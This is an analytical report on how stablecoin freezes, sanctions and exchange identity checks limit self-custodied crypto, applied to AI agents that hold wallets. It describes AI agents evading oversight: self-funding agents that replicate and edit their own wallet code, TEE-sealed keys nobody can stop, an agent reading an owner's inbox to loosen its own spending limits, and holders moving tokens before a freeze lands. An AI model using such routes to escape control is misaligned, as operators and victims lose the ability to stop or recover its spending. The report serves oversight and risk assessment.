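# Stablecoin freezes, mixer sanctions and exchange identity checks as controls on self-custodied crypto, and how far they reach an AI agent's holdings

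## Wallet keys, issued tokens and where outsiders can intervene

Cryptocurrency, or crypto, is digital money whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together without a bank in charge. Owners can leave their crypto with a company, much as depositors leave money with a bank. They can also keep it themselves, which is called self-custody. Control over the crypto then depends only on a secret number, the private key, that no company keeps.

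A bank can block an account because it keeps the books. No one keeps the books in this way for a self-custodied holding, so authorities who want to block one have to act on the companies and services around it. A company that issues a dollar-backed token can freeze that token at a given address. A government can sanction a service that hides the trail of payments. Exchanges, where people change ordinary money into crypto and back, must check who their customers are. How much of a holding these measures can stop depends on what it consists of and whom its holder needs to deal with next. The same question now applies to AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks, because they have begun to use wallets too.

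### From a random number to a final payment

On Ethereum, for example, the largest blockchain on which people run programs, an account starts with a private key *k*, a random 256-bit number that software usually displays as 64 hexadecimal characters. *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the network's documentation, describes how software turns this key into an address. It computes a public key, *K* = *k*·*G*, where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve that all users share, and the multiplication means adding together *k* copies of *G* under the curve's addition rule. It then runs *K* through the hash function Keccak-256, which turns any input into a scrambled 32-byte output, keeps the last 20 bytes and puts "0x" in front. The result is the address, to which anyone can send funds.

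An ordinary computer can derive *K* from *k* in a moment, but nobody knows a practical way to derive *k* from *K*, so an owner can share the address freely. There are roughly 10^77 possible keys, so two parties who each draw one at random will in practice never draw the same one, and no registry like a bank's is needed to allot account numbers or list who has which. A key can be created on a computer with no internet connection. Snake Charmers' programming tutorial *A Developer's Guide to Ethereum, Pt. 2* creates an account in one line of Python and notes that there is "no registration process". Accounts are free, and a program can make a thousand as easily as one.

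To spend from the address, the holder writes an instruction and signs it with the private key. The instruction contains the recipient, the amount, the most the holder will pay in fees and a running number called the nonce. Anyone can work out the public key from the signature and so confirm which account signed, without learning the private key. The network's computers also check that the balance covers the amount and the fee, and that the nonce is the next in line, which prevents the same signed payment from going through twice. They don't check the signer's name, the purpose of the payment or how the signer got the key, so a thief with a copy of the key can sign payments that are as valid as the owner's.

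The signed instruction then goes out to the network and waits in a pool until a validator picks it up, according to *Transactions*, from the same documentation. Validators are the computers that take turns adding blocks of transactions to the ledger, and they collect part of the fee. In the documentation's example, the fee for transferring 1 ether is 0.0042 ether, of which the validator gets 0.00021. Some time later the block becomes final, and changing it would then take an attack on the whole network costing many billions of dollars. A validator may leave a transaction out, but a later one may include it, so one unwilling validator can do little more than delay it. OpenGov Asia, covering a US government report on blockchains, quotes the report's preferred wording: "no one controls with whom and when you can perform transactions", provided the transaction follows the system's rules. The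 core developers who maintain the software do have some say over those rules.

### Who keeps the key, and who issued the asset

A wallet is the program or device through which a holder uses a key. *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a bulletin by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains that wallets store keys, not coins. The coins exist only as entries on the ledger. Under third-party custody, an exchange or specialised custodian holds the keys, and the customer has an account with that company. The customer requests payments, and the company decides whether to sign them.

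Either the user or a company may control the tokens in a product called a "wallet". Circle, the company behind the dollar token USDC, offers a "USDC Wallet" in its app, but under the *USDC App User Agreement* Circle holds the tokens in one pool for many users and may place limits and holds on the account.

Whether an asset has an issuer is a separate question from who keeps the key. Bitcoin and ether are the native coins of their own blockchains and have no issuer, meaning that no company creates or redeems them. An address's ether balance is recorded in that account's own ledger entry and can change only under the network's general rules.

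USDC and USDT are stablecoins, tokens that aim to keep the value of a currency, in this case the dollar. USDC is an issued token. Circle creates it in exchange for dollars, holds a dollar or an equivalent asset for each token in circulation, and redeems it. Balances are stored in a program that Circle put on Ethereum, not in the holders' accounts. The program contains a table of addresses and amounts, and owning 100 USDC means that the table shows 100 beside the owner's address. Circle controls every privileged role in the program, including those that can block an address and pause all transfers. Tether, the company behind USDT, likewise controls a blacklist in its token's program.

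### A payment of 100 USDC, and the same payment in ether

A buyer might move 100 USDC from an exchange account to a self-custodied wallet and use it to pay a seller, who then wants dollars in a bank account.

At first the 100 USDC is only an entry in the exchange's own books. On the blockchain it is part of a larger sum at an address whose key the exchange keeps. To withdraw, the buyer names an address and the exchange signs a transfer to it, though it can decline. Coinbase, a large US exchange, reserves the right to refuse, suspend or restrict accounts with immediate effect, according to the summary in ConductAtlas' *Coinbase User Agreement*. A language model wrote that summary, so it serves only as a pointer to the terms. Circle can also stop the withdrawal if it has blocked the exchange's address or the buyer's, since a blocked address can neither send nor receive Circle's tokens.

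The buyer now holds the key and signs the payment to the seller, which goes to the network as a call to Circle's program. The "to" field contains the program's address, the amount of ether is zero, and the attached data gives the function ("transfer"), the seller's address and the sum, written as 100,000,000 because the program counts in millionths of a USDC. The buyer either pays the fee in ether or signs an authorisation for a relayer, a service that submits the transaction in the buyer's place. No exchange takes part. Circle can stop the payment only if it has already blocked one of the two addresses or paused the token for everyone. The payment cannot be undone afterwards, and Circle's *USDC Terms* warn holders that transfers are "not reversible". Circle could still block the seller's address, which would leave the seller unable to move the 100 USDC.

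Under the same terms, the right to redeem one USDC for one dollar passes with the token, but a holder can exercise it only after opening an account with Circle and passing its identity checks. A seller without an account is not Circle's customer. The other way to cash out is to send the tokens to an exchange. The exchange cannot block the transfer to its address, but it can decline to credit the tokens, or restrict the seller's account and ask questions. After selling the tokens, the exchange orders a bank transfer, which is the first step a bank can object to.

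With 100 dollars' worth of ether in place of the USDC, Circle drops out of every step.

| Step | Who can refuse 100 USDC | Who can refuse the same value in ether |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange account to buyer's wallet | The exchange; Circle | The exchange |
| Buyer's wallet to seller's wallet | Circle | No single party |
| Seller's wallet to an exchange | Circle; the exchange, by not crediting it | The exchange, by not crediting it |
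| Exchange to the seller's bank | The exchange; the bank | The exchange; the bank |

An issuer that freezes the stablecoins in a wallet leaves the bitcoin and ether beside them untouched, as Daodu (2026) also notes in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*. The "no single party" claim does have exceptions. Arbitrum, a separate network that builds on Ethereum, has a Security Council with emergency powers, which Daodu reports it used to freeze 8,425 ether, about $19 million, after a theft in October 2026. Ethereum itself has been rolled back at least once, as Marino and Juels (2025) acknowledge in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*. These were emergency measures that nobody would take for $100.

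### Programs without an operator

Circle's token program is a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that runs when a transaction calls it. A contract has an address and can hold funds, but it has no private key, and its code alone determines what leaves it. Nobody can change that code once it is on Ethereum.

Circle can upgrade USDC, even though deployed contract code can't be changed, because it split the contract in two. A fixed part at the public address forwards every call to a second part that contains the logic, and Circle can point the first part to a new version of the second. If a contract's developers haven't built in a way to switch versions, the contract is fully immutable, and nobody, including its developers, can alter or remove it.

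People have built much of ordinary finance out of smart contracts. A lending program makes loans against collateral and can sell the collateral if it loses too much value. *AI Agents and Crypto* points out that the sale can happen only once data on the blockchain trigger the condition; a contract cannot start running by itself. A trading program holds several assets and exchanges one for another at a price set by a formula. Users don't open accounts, and in the purest cases there is no company a court could order to act. But many of these programs have a team that can adjust settings or that runs the website most people use to reach them.

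The mix of issued tokens and native coins at an address may therefore change within an hour, so an estimate of how much of a holding can be stopped may soon be out of date. An issuer can also block its tokens inside these programs, because a program has an address like any other, but blocking that address would affect everyone with funds in it.

### A public trail without names

The steps of the 100 USDC payment that took place on the blockchain stay public indefinitely. Each transaction has a hash, a unique string of characters that anyone can use to look it up on a block explorer, a website that displays the ledger in readable form (Cyfrin Updraft, *The Lifecycle of a Transaction*). The explorer shows the time and amount of each transfer, from an exchange's address to the buyer's, then to the seller's, then to another exchange's.

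The viewer does not see a name. Establishing who or what controls an address is called attribution, and in this payment the two exchanges hold most of the information needed. The first knows who requested the withdrawal, and the second knows whose account received the deposit, so an investigator with legal access to both can identify a person at each end. Marino and Juels accept that contact with an exchange can undo the pseudonymity of an address, but they expect that tracing funds back to an individual will often be very difficult. Attribution also doesn't stop funds from moving. An investigator may watch a known thief's ether move from address to address and have nobody to ask to stop it.

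### The three levers

A stablecoin issuer such as Circle or Tether can freeze its token at any address it knows, without the private key, the holder's name or the holder's cooperation. This makes the freeze the only control that acts directly on assets in a self-custodied wallet. It covers only the issuer's own token, and it must take effect before the holder's next transfer.

Sanctions target services that payments pass through, especially mixers, which pool deposits so that observers cannot easily link a withdrawal to its deposit. A government can forbid people and companies under its jurisdiction to deal with such a service, and it can prosecute those who run it. If the service is an immutable contract, it keeps running anyway, and the pressure falls on users and on firms that might later receive the money. The ban does not directly remove funds from the wallet of someone who ignores it.

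Exchanges are the on-ramps where money enters crypto and the off-ramps where it leaves. They hold the keys to funds deposited with them, so they can stop any of those assets from moving, including ether. They also run identity checks (KYC, for "know your customer"), which tie a person or company to an address. These controls apply only when the holder uses an exchange. If a seller accepts crypto directly, as in the payment between the two wallets above, no exchange is involved.

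### When the key holder is an AI agent

No step from generating the random number to making the final payment requires a human signer. Marino and Juels find this alarming. They argue that assets no one can generally freeze, payments no one can reverse and addresses without names create a new kind of danger when used by software that errs or pursues aims its developers did not intend. They would count access to crypto, by itself, among the dangerous capabilities that developers test their models for. They also grant that exchanges and the controls in stablecoin contracts reduce the danger, and several of their proposed defences rely on them.

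*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, argues that owning a wallet does not make an agent independent. The wallet automates the agent's payments, but the operator can still shut down the model or the servers it runs on. That is true of most agents today, but shutting down a server does not block an address, and anyone with a copy of the key can keep signing transactions. The operator has firmer control over the money when the controls are built into the wallet. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls the plain private key, which gives its holder unilateral control, a poor fit for agents and recommends wallets with spending caps, approved counterparties and emergency revocation. Someone behind an agent with such a wallet can refuse a payment, whereas no one behind the buyer in the 100 USDC example could.

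Having an agent hold the keys also affects some of these controls more than others. A freeze works on an address regardless of who or what controls it. Sanctions bind people and companies, so they reach an agent only through its operator and the parties it deals with. An identity check requires a person or company to verify, so an agent needs one willing to complete the check on its behalf.

We therefore need to estimate the reachable share, which is the part of a holding, by value, that some outside party could find, may lawfully block and could block in time. Each condition can fail on its own. Outsiders may be unable to find an agent's freezable tokens if nobody has connected the address to the agent, and they usually can't block ether even at a well-known address because no one has the power to do so. When an AI agent holds the key, which of the three controls still work, and on how much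 of its holdings?

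## What an AI agent holds and who has its key

An assessor estimating how much of an agent's money outsiders could keep from moving starts by listing the addresses the agent uses, the assets at each address, and who can sign or refuse to sign for it. Who signs can matter more than the type of asset. No issuer can freeze bitcoin or ether, but a company that keeps the agent's key can refuse to sign a bitcoin transfer as easily as a USDC one.

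### Four arrangements for the key

With a provider-held key, a wallet company keeps the private key on its own systems and signs the agent's requests that fall within the owner's limits. With co-signing, the agent drafts a transaction and a person must approve it, usually on a separate device. An agent-readable key is stored in a file or in memory that the agent's program can read, so the agent can sign any payment by itself. With a sealed key, the agent's code runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The code creates the key there, and neither the developer nor the company that runs the machine (the host) can read it.

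| Arrangement | Who can stop USDC at the address | Who can stop bitcoin or ether there |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-held key | The provider; the owner; Circle | The provider; the owner |
| Co-signing | The person who approves; Circle | The person who approves |
| Agent-readable key | Circle | No single party, though an owner with a copy of the key could empty the wallet first |
| Sealed key | Circle; the host, by switching off the machine | The host, by switching off the machine |

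A provider decides whether to allow a transfer before it happens, whereas an issuer has to freeze funds before the holder moves them. The provider still needs a reason to refuse, and automatic limits block only payments that break them, so a thief who has tricked an agent can drain its wallet in small permitted payments. The provider also keeps this control only while nobody else has a copy of the key.

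### Wallets whose provider controls the key

Coinbase launched a wallet product for agents on 11 February 2026. According to Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, owners can cap an agent's spending per session and per transaction. The key stays in Coinbase's infrastructure and is never exposed to the language model, and automatic screening blocks transfers that Coinbase considers high-risk. Elsewhere Coinbase calls the product a "self-custody wallet", which is misleading because a company that keeps the key and screens the transfers can stop them.

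The agent's permissions depend on the version. In the one that gives an AI assistant a set of payment tools, the agent can only pay for online services, and only the owner can change the limits, add money or send USDC to an address of their choice, according to Coinbase's documentation. In the command-line version, the agent can also send USDC to any Ethereum address and swap tokens, according to Base, the blockchain that Coinbase built. Coinbase could still refuse to sign transactions in any token that the agent swaps into.

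In spring 2026 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, previewed Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Payments, which it built with Coinbase and the payments company Stripe. According to AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026), a developer connects a wallet from Coinbase or from Stripe's Privy service and sets a spending limit for each session. Once the user has authorised it, the agent pays without further approval. The user can load the wallet with stablecoins or from a debit card. A debit card ties the wallet to a named bank customer. The user can revoke the agent's access at any time, and AWS states that the agent then cannot sign until the user restores access.

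AWS's tutorial for one agent program, *Build OpenClaw agents that transact with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, adds limits that a person sets in advance on recipients, assets, networks, payment size, total budget and expiry date. The asset limit simplifies the inventory, because an agent that may pay only in USDC has little reason to hold anything else.

Circle offers agent wallets too, and splits the key into two shares, both needed for every signature. Circle can't move the funds without the owner's authorisation, and it screens each transfer against sanctions before submitting it. Circle also issues USDC, so it can stop a USDC payment either by refusing to co-sign or by freezing the tokens at the address.

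The owner logs in to the wallet with a code sent by email, which starts a seven-day session. Circle warns that an agent with access to the owner's inbox can log in and carry out every wallet operation. Circle also uses emailed codes to confirm changes to the lists of allowed and blocked recipients, so an agent that can read the inbox could presumably approve changes to its own restrictions.

### Transactions that wait for a person

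MoonPay (2026), a crypto payments company, added support in March for signing an agent's transactions on Ledger devices, which keep a private key off the computer. The agent can trade on Ethereum, Solana and other blockchains, but the user approves each transaction on the device. In Ledger's own design for agents that run remotely, the agent sends a structured request to a queue, and the owner approves or rejects it later. A transfer therefore doesn't go through without the owner's approval, whether it is in bitcoin or USDC.

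Approval works best for large, infrequent transfers. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that payments through x402, a protocol that agents use to buy data and computing, average $0.52, and that a person's time can cost more than the payment. Owners of such agents have good reason to set a spending cap and stop checking individual payments. They can still revoke access, but they may notice a problem only after the agent has spent the cap.

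### Keys within the agent's reach, and keys in sealed hardware

Browser Use, which rents out web browsers for agents to operate, accepts payment from both hosted and local wallets. Its *x402 agent wallets* contrasts the wallet that Coinbase hosts with AgentCash, which runs on the user's own machine and is meant for coding agents. Coding agents usually need to read files on that machine, so one may be able to read and copy the wallet's key as well.

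Sealing the key in secure hardware prevents such copying. According to *The Agent Economy* (2026), the hardware can issue a signed statement, called an attestation, proving to outsiders that the running code matches a published fingerprint, that the hardware is genuine, and that secrets such as private keys have not leaked. Sealing also protects the key from the host, but it requires trust in the hardware's manufacturer, as *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) acknowledges.

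Such hosting is already on sale. EigenCloud's *Credits and Billing* lists prices in USDC for running what it calls a "sovereign agent". The smallest machine with a TEE costs $53.99 a month, and the agent's use of a language model costs extra.

The host can still switch the machine off. If the key exists only inside that machine, the money stays at its address and nobody can spend it. This prevents spending more reliably than shutting down an agent with a readable key, which someone may have copied. But it returns nothing to a victim, and it fails if the developer arranged for the same code to recover its key on another machine.

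Secure hardware can also strengthen an owner's control. Turnkey, a key-management company, keeps clients' keys in TEEs and checks each signing request against spending caps, rate limits and lists of approved recipients, according to the survey *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026). The assessor therefore needs to know who can change the rules the hardware enforces. Turnkey's clients can tighten their rules, but the developer of a sealed agent can tighten its rules only if the code already allows it.

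### How an agent pays with x402

Many agents pay through x402, which Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare developed and launched in May 2025. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a response code that the web's engineers set aside in 1997 and that, as Visa recounts, hardly anyone used because card fees made tiny payments uneconomic. A payment goes as follows:

1. The agent's program asks a server for something, such as a page of data or a web search.
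2. The server replies with code 402 and the terms of payment.
3. The program signs an authorisation for a fixed amount. The authorisation follows a standard called EIP-3009.
4. A relayer, which x402 calls a facilitator, submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
5. The server delivers what the agent asked for.

No step requires the agent to open an account with the seller. Browser Use's *Browser Agents Can Now Pay With Crypto* says, "Your crypto wallet is your account." A wallet provider can still decline to sign in step 3, a facilitator can decline to relay in step 4, and Circle can block the payer's or the seller's address. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which has the most complete count so far, identifies 30 facilitators in all and finds that one relays 63.54% of the payments on Base. A refusal by that company would stop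 only the payments that pass through it.

x402 payments are usually made in USDC, according to Ling and colleagues. Their count can't show USDC's exact share, because they identified payments by an event that the USDC contract records, which excluded payments in any other token. *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), by the blockchain-indexing company Bitquery, has the same limitation. An agent that uses x402 very probably holds some USDC, which Circle can freeze, but these counts don't show what else is in its wallet.

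### How much of the traffic is genuine

An operator who wants x402 to look busy can pay itself at almost no cost, because the facilitator covers the network fee and the seller receives the full amount. The addresses don't show who owns them. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million payments on Base worth $44.1 million between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, and traced where the money came from and where it went. For 54% of the value, the payer was paying itself or the money circulated inside a closed group of wallets. Three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025.

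That leaves at most $20.3 million that could be genuine. Only $187,861 can be shown to have reached a service listed in the protocol's public catalogue. The true figure lies between the two, since an unlisted recipient may be a real business, and a payment inside a linked group may be for real sales on a platform that manages its customers' wallets.

In a joint report with the data firm Artemis, Visa estimates that 109.6 million payments worth $15.0 million were made up to 21 April 2026. Artemis first removed test payments and wash trades, in which an operator trades with itself. The average is about 14 cents per payment, although Visa describes it as a fraction of a cent. The research firm Four Pillars notes that Artemis keeps its filtering rules private so that operators can't evade them, which makes the filter hard to check. The filter classed an average of 63.94% of x402 transactions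 as "gamed" between November 2025 and February 2026, and 90.21% on the worst day.

Averaged over time, Visa's total is roughly $45,000 a day, and Ling and colleagues' range is $670 to $72,000 a day. The news outlet Forkast estimates real volume at $28,000 to $40,000 a day. These estimates are less independent than they appear, because Forkast, too, relies partly on Artemis.

Some published totals are much larger. Bitquery counted $2.59 billion on five blockchains in August 2026, but 88% of it passed through a single contract that people use to move USDC between blockchains. The other $317 million includes shop purchases and deposits at a trading venue. Bitquery then picked out the payments that looked like agents', mainly by their tiny size, and found that two repeating loops made up 83% of them, which left about 2.2 million payments a month. It values agent payments on Base and Polygon at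 $57,000 in total, but the Polygon loop alone accounts for that sum, with 5.7 million payments of one cent each. The real total must be somewhat higher, though still tiny compared with $2.59 billion.

These figures measure spending, not savings. An agent that made a thousand 14-cent payments a day would need only $140 in its wallet each day. An agent with a large balance must have received it some other way, for example from its owner, donors, trading or theft.

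### Agents with money of their own

An agent could in principle support itself. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives the condition as E[*R*] ≥ *C*, where E[*R*] is the agent's expected revenue and *C* is its spending on computing, tools, storage and transaction fees. An agent that earns more than *C* could rent more machines and start copies of itself, each with its own wallet.

Few sellers on x402 could meet that condition today. Bitquery found that the median seller on Base took in $2.50 in August 2026, less than a twentieth of the price of EigenCloud's smallest machine with a TEE. A small group of about 1,300 sellers did better, taking ten or more payments each in July, and roughly three quarters of them were still trading a month later. Some agents may cover their costs, but most selling this way would need someone to top up their wallets.

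Conway Research describes its open-source program *Automaton* as the first AI that can "earn its own existence". On its first run, the software creates an Ethereum wallet for the agent, and the agent then has to pay for its own computing. It switches to a cheaper language model when its balance runs low and stops when the balance reaches zero. It can also start copies of itself and fund their wallets. According to the crypto news outlet Bankless, Conway Research sells servers and access to language models for stablecoins, without requiring a human account.

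The project's description gives no accounts showing that any agent covered its costs, so it documents a design and not a verified case. According to the description, the agent may edit its own source code while running, apart from some protected files, and that code includes the part that manages the wallet. The key is therefore probably within reach of both the agent and whoever controls the machine it runs on. The person who launched the agent has full rights to audit its changes, but the commands listed for that person only check the agent's status, read its logs and add funds. Conway could stop selling the agent computing, and Circle could freeze any USDC in its wallet, but neither could stop it from spending ether.

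Spore.fun is the clearest example of sealed keys. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a work of speculative design, describes it second-hand as a live experiment in which language-model agents on TEE-secured infrastructure held their own wallets, paid for their own use of language models and evolved, with no human able to stop them. That last claim goes too far if it includes the hosts, who can still switch off a machine even though they can't read its contents.

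Truth Terminal, a chatbot that became famous in 2024 for promoting a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, is the best-known agent with a fortune. Blockmedia's *The Dawn of Web4* calls it the first AI millionaire, with over $30 million in its wallets. This is evidence that agents can attract funds, but it does not show that Truth Terminal could spend the money, because its developer may hold the keys.

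### Registering an agent

Several schemes are meant to show outsiders which agent they are dealing with. ERC-8004, a public register that opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and soon afterwards on two other blockchains, gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. An entry can also name the wallet where the agent receives payments. To change that wallet, the registrant must supply a signature from the new one, which proves that someone controlled the new address at that moment. This could save an investigator much of the work of connecting an address to an agent.

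In practice the register contains few working agents. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all of the more than 170,000 entries made up to 13 May 2026 and checked the linked files. Only 3% of the entries on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file and at least one live service. On Ethereum, 1% of the wallets owned 58.5% of the entries. The register identifies an entry's owner only by an address, and owners can sell or give away their entries. The register's ratings offer little help, since Xiong and colleagues found signs of coordination among 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, and calculated that faking a rating costs a few cents or less.

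Tracing how wallets were funded can reveal more than the register does. When Ling and colleagues treated each wallet on Base as a separate customer, it took 112 of them to account for half of all x402 payments. When they grouped wallets whose first money came from the same source, it took three operators. A known weakness of this method is that a company managing wallets for many unrelated customers may fund them all from one account, which would make them look like one operator. The method also doesn't identify the people behind the addresses it groups.

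Card companies' schemes, such as the Trusted Agent Protocol, extend existing card systems, with their fraud checks and authorisation rules, to purchases that an agent starts. They work well when the agent spends from someone's card, but they can't identify an agent that pays from its own wallet to a seller who doesn't use the scheme.

### Who answers for an agent's transfers

If an agent buys the wrong thing, or a malicious instruction redirects its spending, responsibility might fall on the person who gave it the task, the platform that ran it, the company that built the model, or the merchant. Visa lists all four and notes that existing laws were not written for this kind of delegation and that clear precedents may not exist yet. The rules for reversing card payments are designed for a single order placed at human speed, whereas agents may make thousands of payments an hour and pass money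 through other agents.

The key arrangement affects what a claimant could prove, though it does not settle who is legally liable. If a person approved the transaction on a Ledger device, that approval is direct evidence that someone agreed to the payment. A user who authorised an agent through AWS agreed to a budget but not to each purchase, and might argue that the agent went beyond the task. If the agent can read the key, a signature shows only that someone or something with the key signed. An attestation from secure hardware can show which code signed, which points towards the code's developer. A developer who takes a share of the agent's income, as one model in *Self-Sovereign Agent* provides, would find it harder to deny involvement.

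Controls that stop money from moving, such as a wallet provider refusing a suspicious transfer, can work before anyone establishes who is at fault. But a victim who wants compensation needs someone to sue, and if a sealed agent has no identifiable operator, the victim may be able to sue only the developer and the host.

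## How Tether and Circle freeze tokens, how fast and how often

A victim with nobody to sue may still get the money frozen, because a freeze works under any of the four key arrangements. How much of an agent's holding a freeze would catch depends on how Tether and Circle use the power, and they use it very differently.

### The blacklist in Tether's contract

Tether's contract on Ethereum has a table of balances and a second table, `isBlackListed`, which records true or false for each address. Three functions act on blacklisted addresses, and only the contract's owner address, which Tether controls, can call them. *USDT Freeze 2026* (2026), a guide by the blockchain security company BlockSec, reproduces the source code of the first, `addBlackList`, which has been public since 2017. The function takes one address as an input named `_evilUser`, sets that address's entry to true and publishes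 a notice of the change, known as an event.

The second function, `removeBlackList`, sets the entry back to false. It leaves the balance unchanged and applies to the whole address, so Tether can't release part of a balance, as BlockSec points out. The third, `destroyBlackFunds`, sets the balance of a blacklisted address to zero and reduces the total supply of USDT by the same amount. The contract rejects the call if the address isn't already blacklisted.

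Tron, a blockchain popular for USDT payments because transfers cost little, has its own version of the USDT contract with the same three functions. Each blockchain has a separate blacklist, according to BlockSec's *USDT Blacklist 2026* (2026). A freeze on Ethereum therefore does not affect the same holder's USDT on Tron, and an assessor has to check each blockchain.

A frozen address can still receive USDT. In the USDT code, `addBlackList` only sets a flag, which blocks transfers out of the address but not into it. Bitquery's *The Tether Freeze Regime* (2026) rebuilt the history of every address that Tether froze on Ethereum and Tron up to 12 August 2026, and found that close to three in ten went on receiving USDT after the freeze, $918 million in all. Sources disagree on this point, and BlockSec has given both answers. Its report on the freezes of 2025 states that a frozen address can neither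 send nor receive, while its 2026 guide and its *USDT Freeze & Blacklist Checker* state that incoming transfers can still arrive.

Anyone can look up an address in `isBlackListed` before paying, so Bitquery goes too far in adding that the payers had no signal on the blockchain that the money would be stuck. An ordinary wallet may not run this check, but the developer of an agent that pays in USDT could easily build it in.

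The blacklister, a privileged role in Circle's USDC contract, can add addresses to a blacklist or remove them. A blacklisted address can't send or receive USDC, so a payment to a blocked seller fails and the buyer keeps the money. An agent with a frozen USDT address could keep earning USDT that it can't spend, whereas one with a blacklisted USDC address would stop being paid in USDC.

### From a request to a frozen balance

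According to BlockSec, Tether freezes addresses in three situations. First, police or another agency may identify wallets in an investigation and send a request citing legal grounds, though in urgent cases Tether has acted on an informal email before the formal papers arrived. Second, since December 2023 Tether has frozen every address on the sanctions list of the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) without waiting for a request. Third, it acts on its own monitoring and on leads from the T3 Financial Crime Unit, which it runs with Tron and the analytics firm TRM Labs.

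BlockSec's publications also conflict on what most often prompts a freeze. The report on 2025 puts requests from agencies first. The 2026 guide puts Tether's own risk models first, because Tether froze far more addresses in 2025 than the published number of agency requests. That doesn't follow, since one request can name hundreds of addresses. On 12 July 2025 Tether froze 796 wallets holding a total of $1.99 million, according to DailyCoin's *Inside Tether's Freeze Machine*, and many probably belonged to a single US case about financing in Gaza. In mid-2025 Tether reported that it had blocked over 5,000 wallets, more than 2,800 of them together with US agencies. Agency requests therefore probably account for most frozen addresses.

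Several Tether officials must approve each freeze, and the holder gets no warning. The order must then be signed through a multi-signature wallet, a contract that acts once enough of its keyholders have approved. On Tron, one signer submits a proposal, and a second signer's confirmation carries it out. The wallet is the owner address of the USDT contract, which checks only that the call comes from that address. Seen from the USDT contract alone, the power is therefore the "single key" that Bitquery describes.

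A freeze takes effect when a block includes the order, and anyone can then see it. On 9 November 2026 Tether froze, in a single block, five Ethereum addresses holding about 24.35 million USDT (EconoTimes, *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT*, 2026). The tracing service MistTrack found transactions involving those addresses from 2021 and 2023, so some of the tokens may have sat there for years. The record includes the time and the address but no reason, because Tether doesn't publish one for each freeze.

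### Burning frozen tokens and issuing new ones

A freeze alone doesn't return money to anyone. To move the value, Tether destroys, or burns, the frozen tokens and creates the same amount elsewhere, which usually requires a court order. On Ethereum, the new tokens first appear at the contract owner's address, and Tether then sends them to the victim or agency in a separate transfer. The contract doesn't link the burn to the new tokens, so an outsider can't tell from the burn who received the money, or whether anyone did. USDT is a claim on Tether's reserves, so if Tether burned tokens without replacing them, the claim would disappear and the company would keep the reserves.

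Bitquery counted $1.43 billion destroyed at 2,434 addresses by 12 August 2026. Tether put the amount reissued to victims and law enforcement at about 1.2 billion USDT in early November, according to The Paypers (2026), and later raised it to 1.28 billion, according to COINTURK's *Tether, dondurulan USDT'lerin 1,28 milyar dolarını yeniden ihraç etti*. That leaves at least $150 million in destroyed tokens outside Tether's total, some of which may belong to cases that are still open.

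Reissuing frozen tokens takes much longer than freezing them. On 18 June 2025 Tether destroyed just under $196 million of tokens in 24 seconds, the largest burn in a single day. The biggest balance, $87.5 million, had been frozen since November 2023. A claimant has to prove ownership, which can involve police investigations and court judgments in more than one country, and COINTURK puts the wait at months or years. COINTURK also cites a Bloomberg report that Tether's lawyers have brought up reissue fees of up to 20% in some cases. Tether says the fees help cover the service's legal costs.

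### The minutes between proposal and freeze

Tether's signers approve freezes in public, so a holder can see a freeze order and move the tokens before it takes effect. BlockSec examined all 8,310 proposals that Tether carried out from November 2017 to February 2026. In 449 of them, about one in 19, the target moved money during the delay, $215.5 million in total. AMLBot's earlier *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025* put the total since 2017 at about $78 million.

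Of that total, $132.4 million left on Tron and $83.1 million on Ethereum. In the largest escape, on Tron on 5 June 2025, a target moved $37.3 million, about 17% of BlockSec's total, within 3 minutes and 42 seconds of the proposal. The fastest target moved its funds in 3 seconds. Targets were still escaping on 25 July 2026, when Tether carried out three freezes on addresses whose balances had already moved.

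Most targets that moved money took longer. The median first transfer came 77 minutes after the proposal, so in about half of the 449 cases Tether still hadn't carried out the freeze more than an hour after proposing it. These delays exceed the "up to 44 minutes" mentioned in BlockSec's report on 2025. If Tether had carried out every freeze within an hour, it would have prevented at least half of these escapes, though not the largest one.

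BlockSec's total is nearly three times AMLBot's. Escapes after the earlier count may explain part of the gap, and the two firms may define an escape differently. Both totals may include holders who were making ordinary payments without knowing about the proposal, so they don't establish motive.

Tether defends the delay as a result of requiring several approvals, which protects a system worth over $100 billion from abuse by one insider. That is a reason to require several signatures, but not to publish the proposed freeze before they are collected. Some multi-signature wallets collect approvals privately and put only the completed order on the blockchain, which would give the same protection without warning the address's owner.

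The loss BlockSec reports, $215.5 million over more than eight years, is small compared with the $1.58 billion that Tether froze on Tron in the first six months of 2026.

### The weeks and months before a proposal

Far more money leaves an address before Tether proposes a freeze than after. Bitquery measured the time from an address's first incoming payment to its freeze, and the share of incoming money that had already left by then.

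| Time from first payment to freeze | Share already gone, Ethereum | Share already gone, Tron |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 41.0% | 71.9% |
| 8 to 30 days | 71.9% | 82.1% |
| 31 to 180 days | 71.7% | 94.8% |
| Over 180 days | 88.3% | 99.2% |

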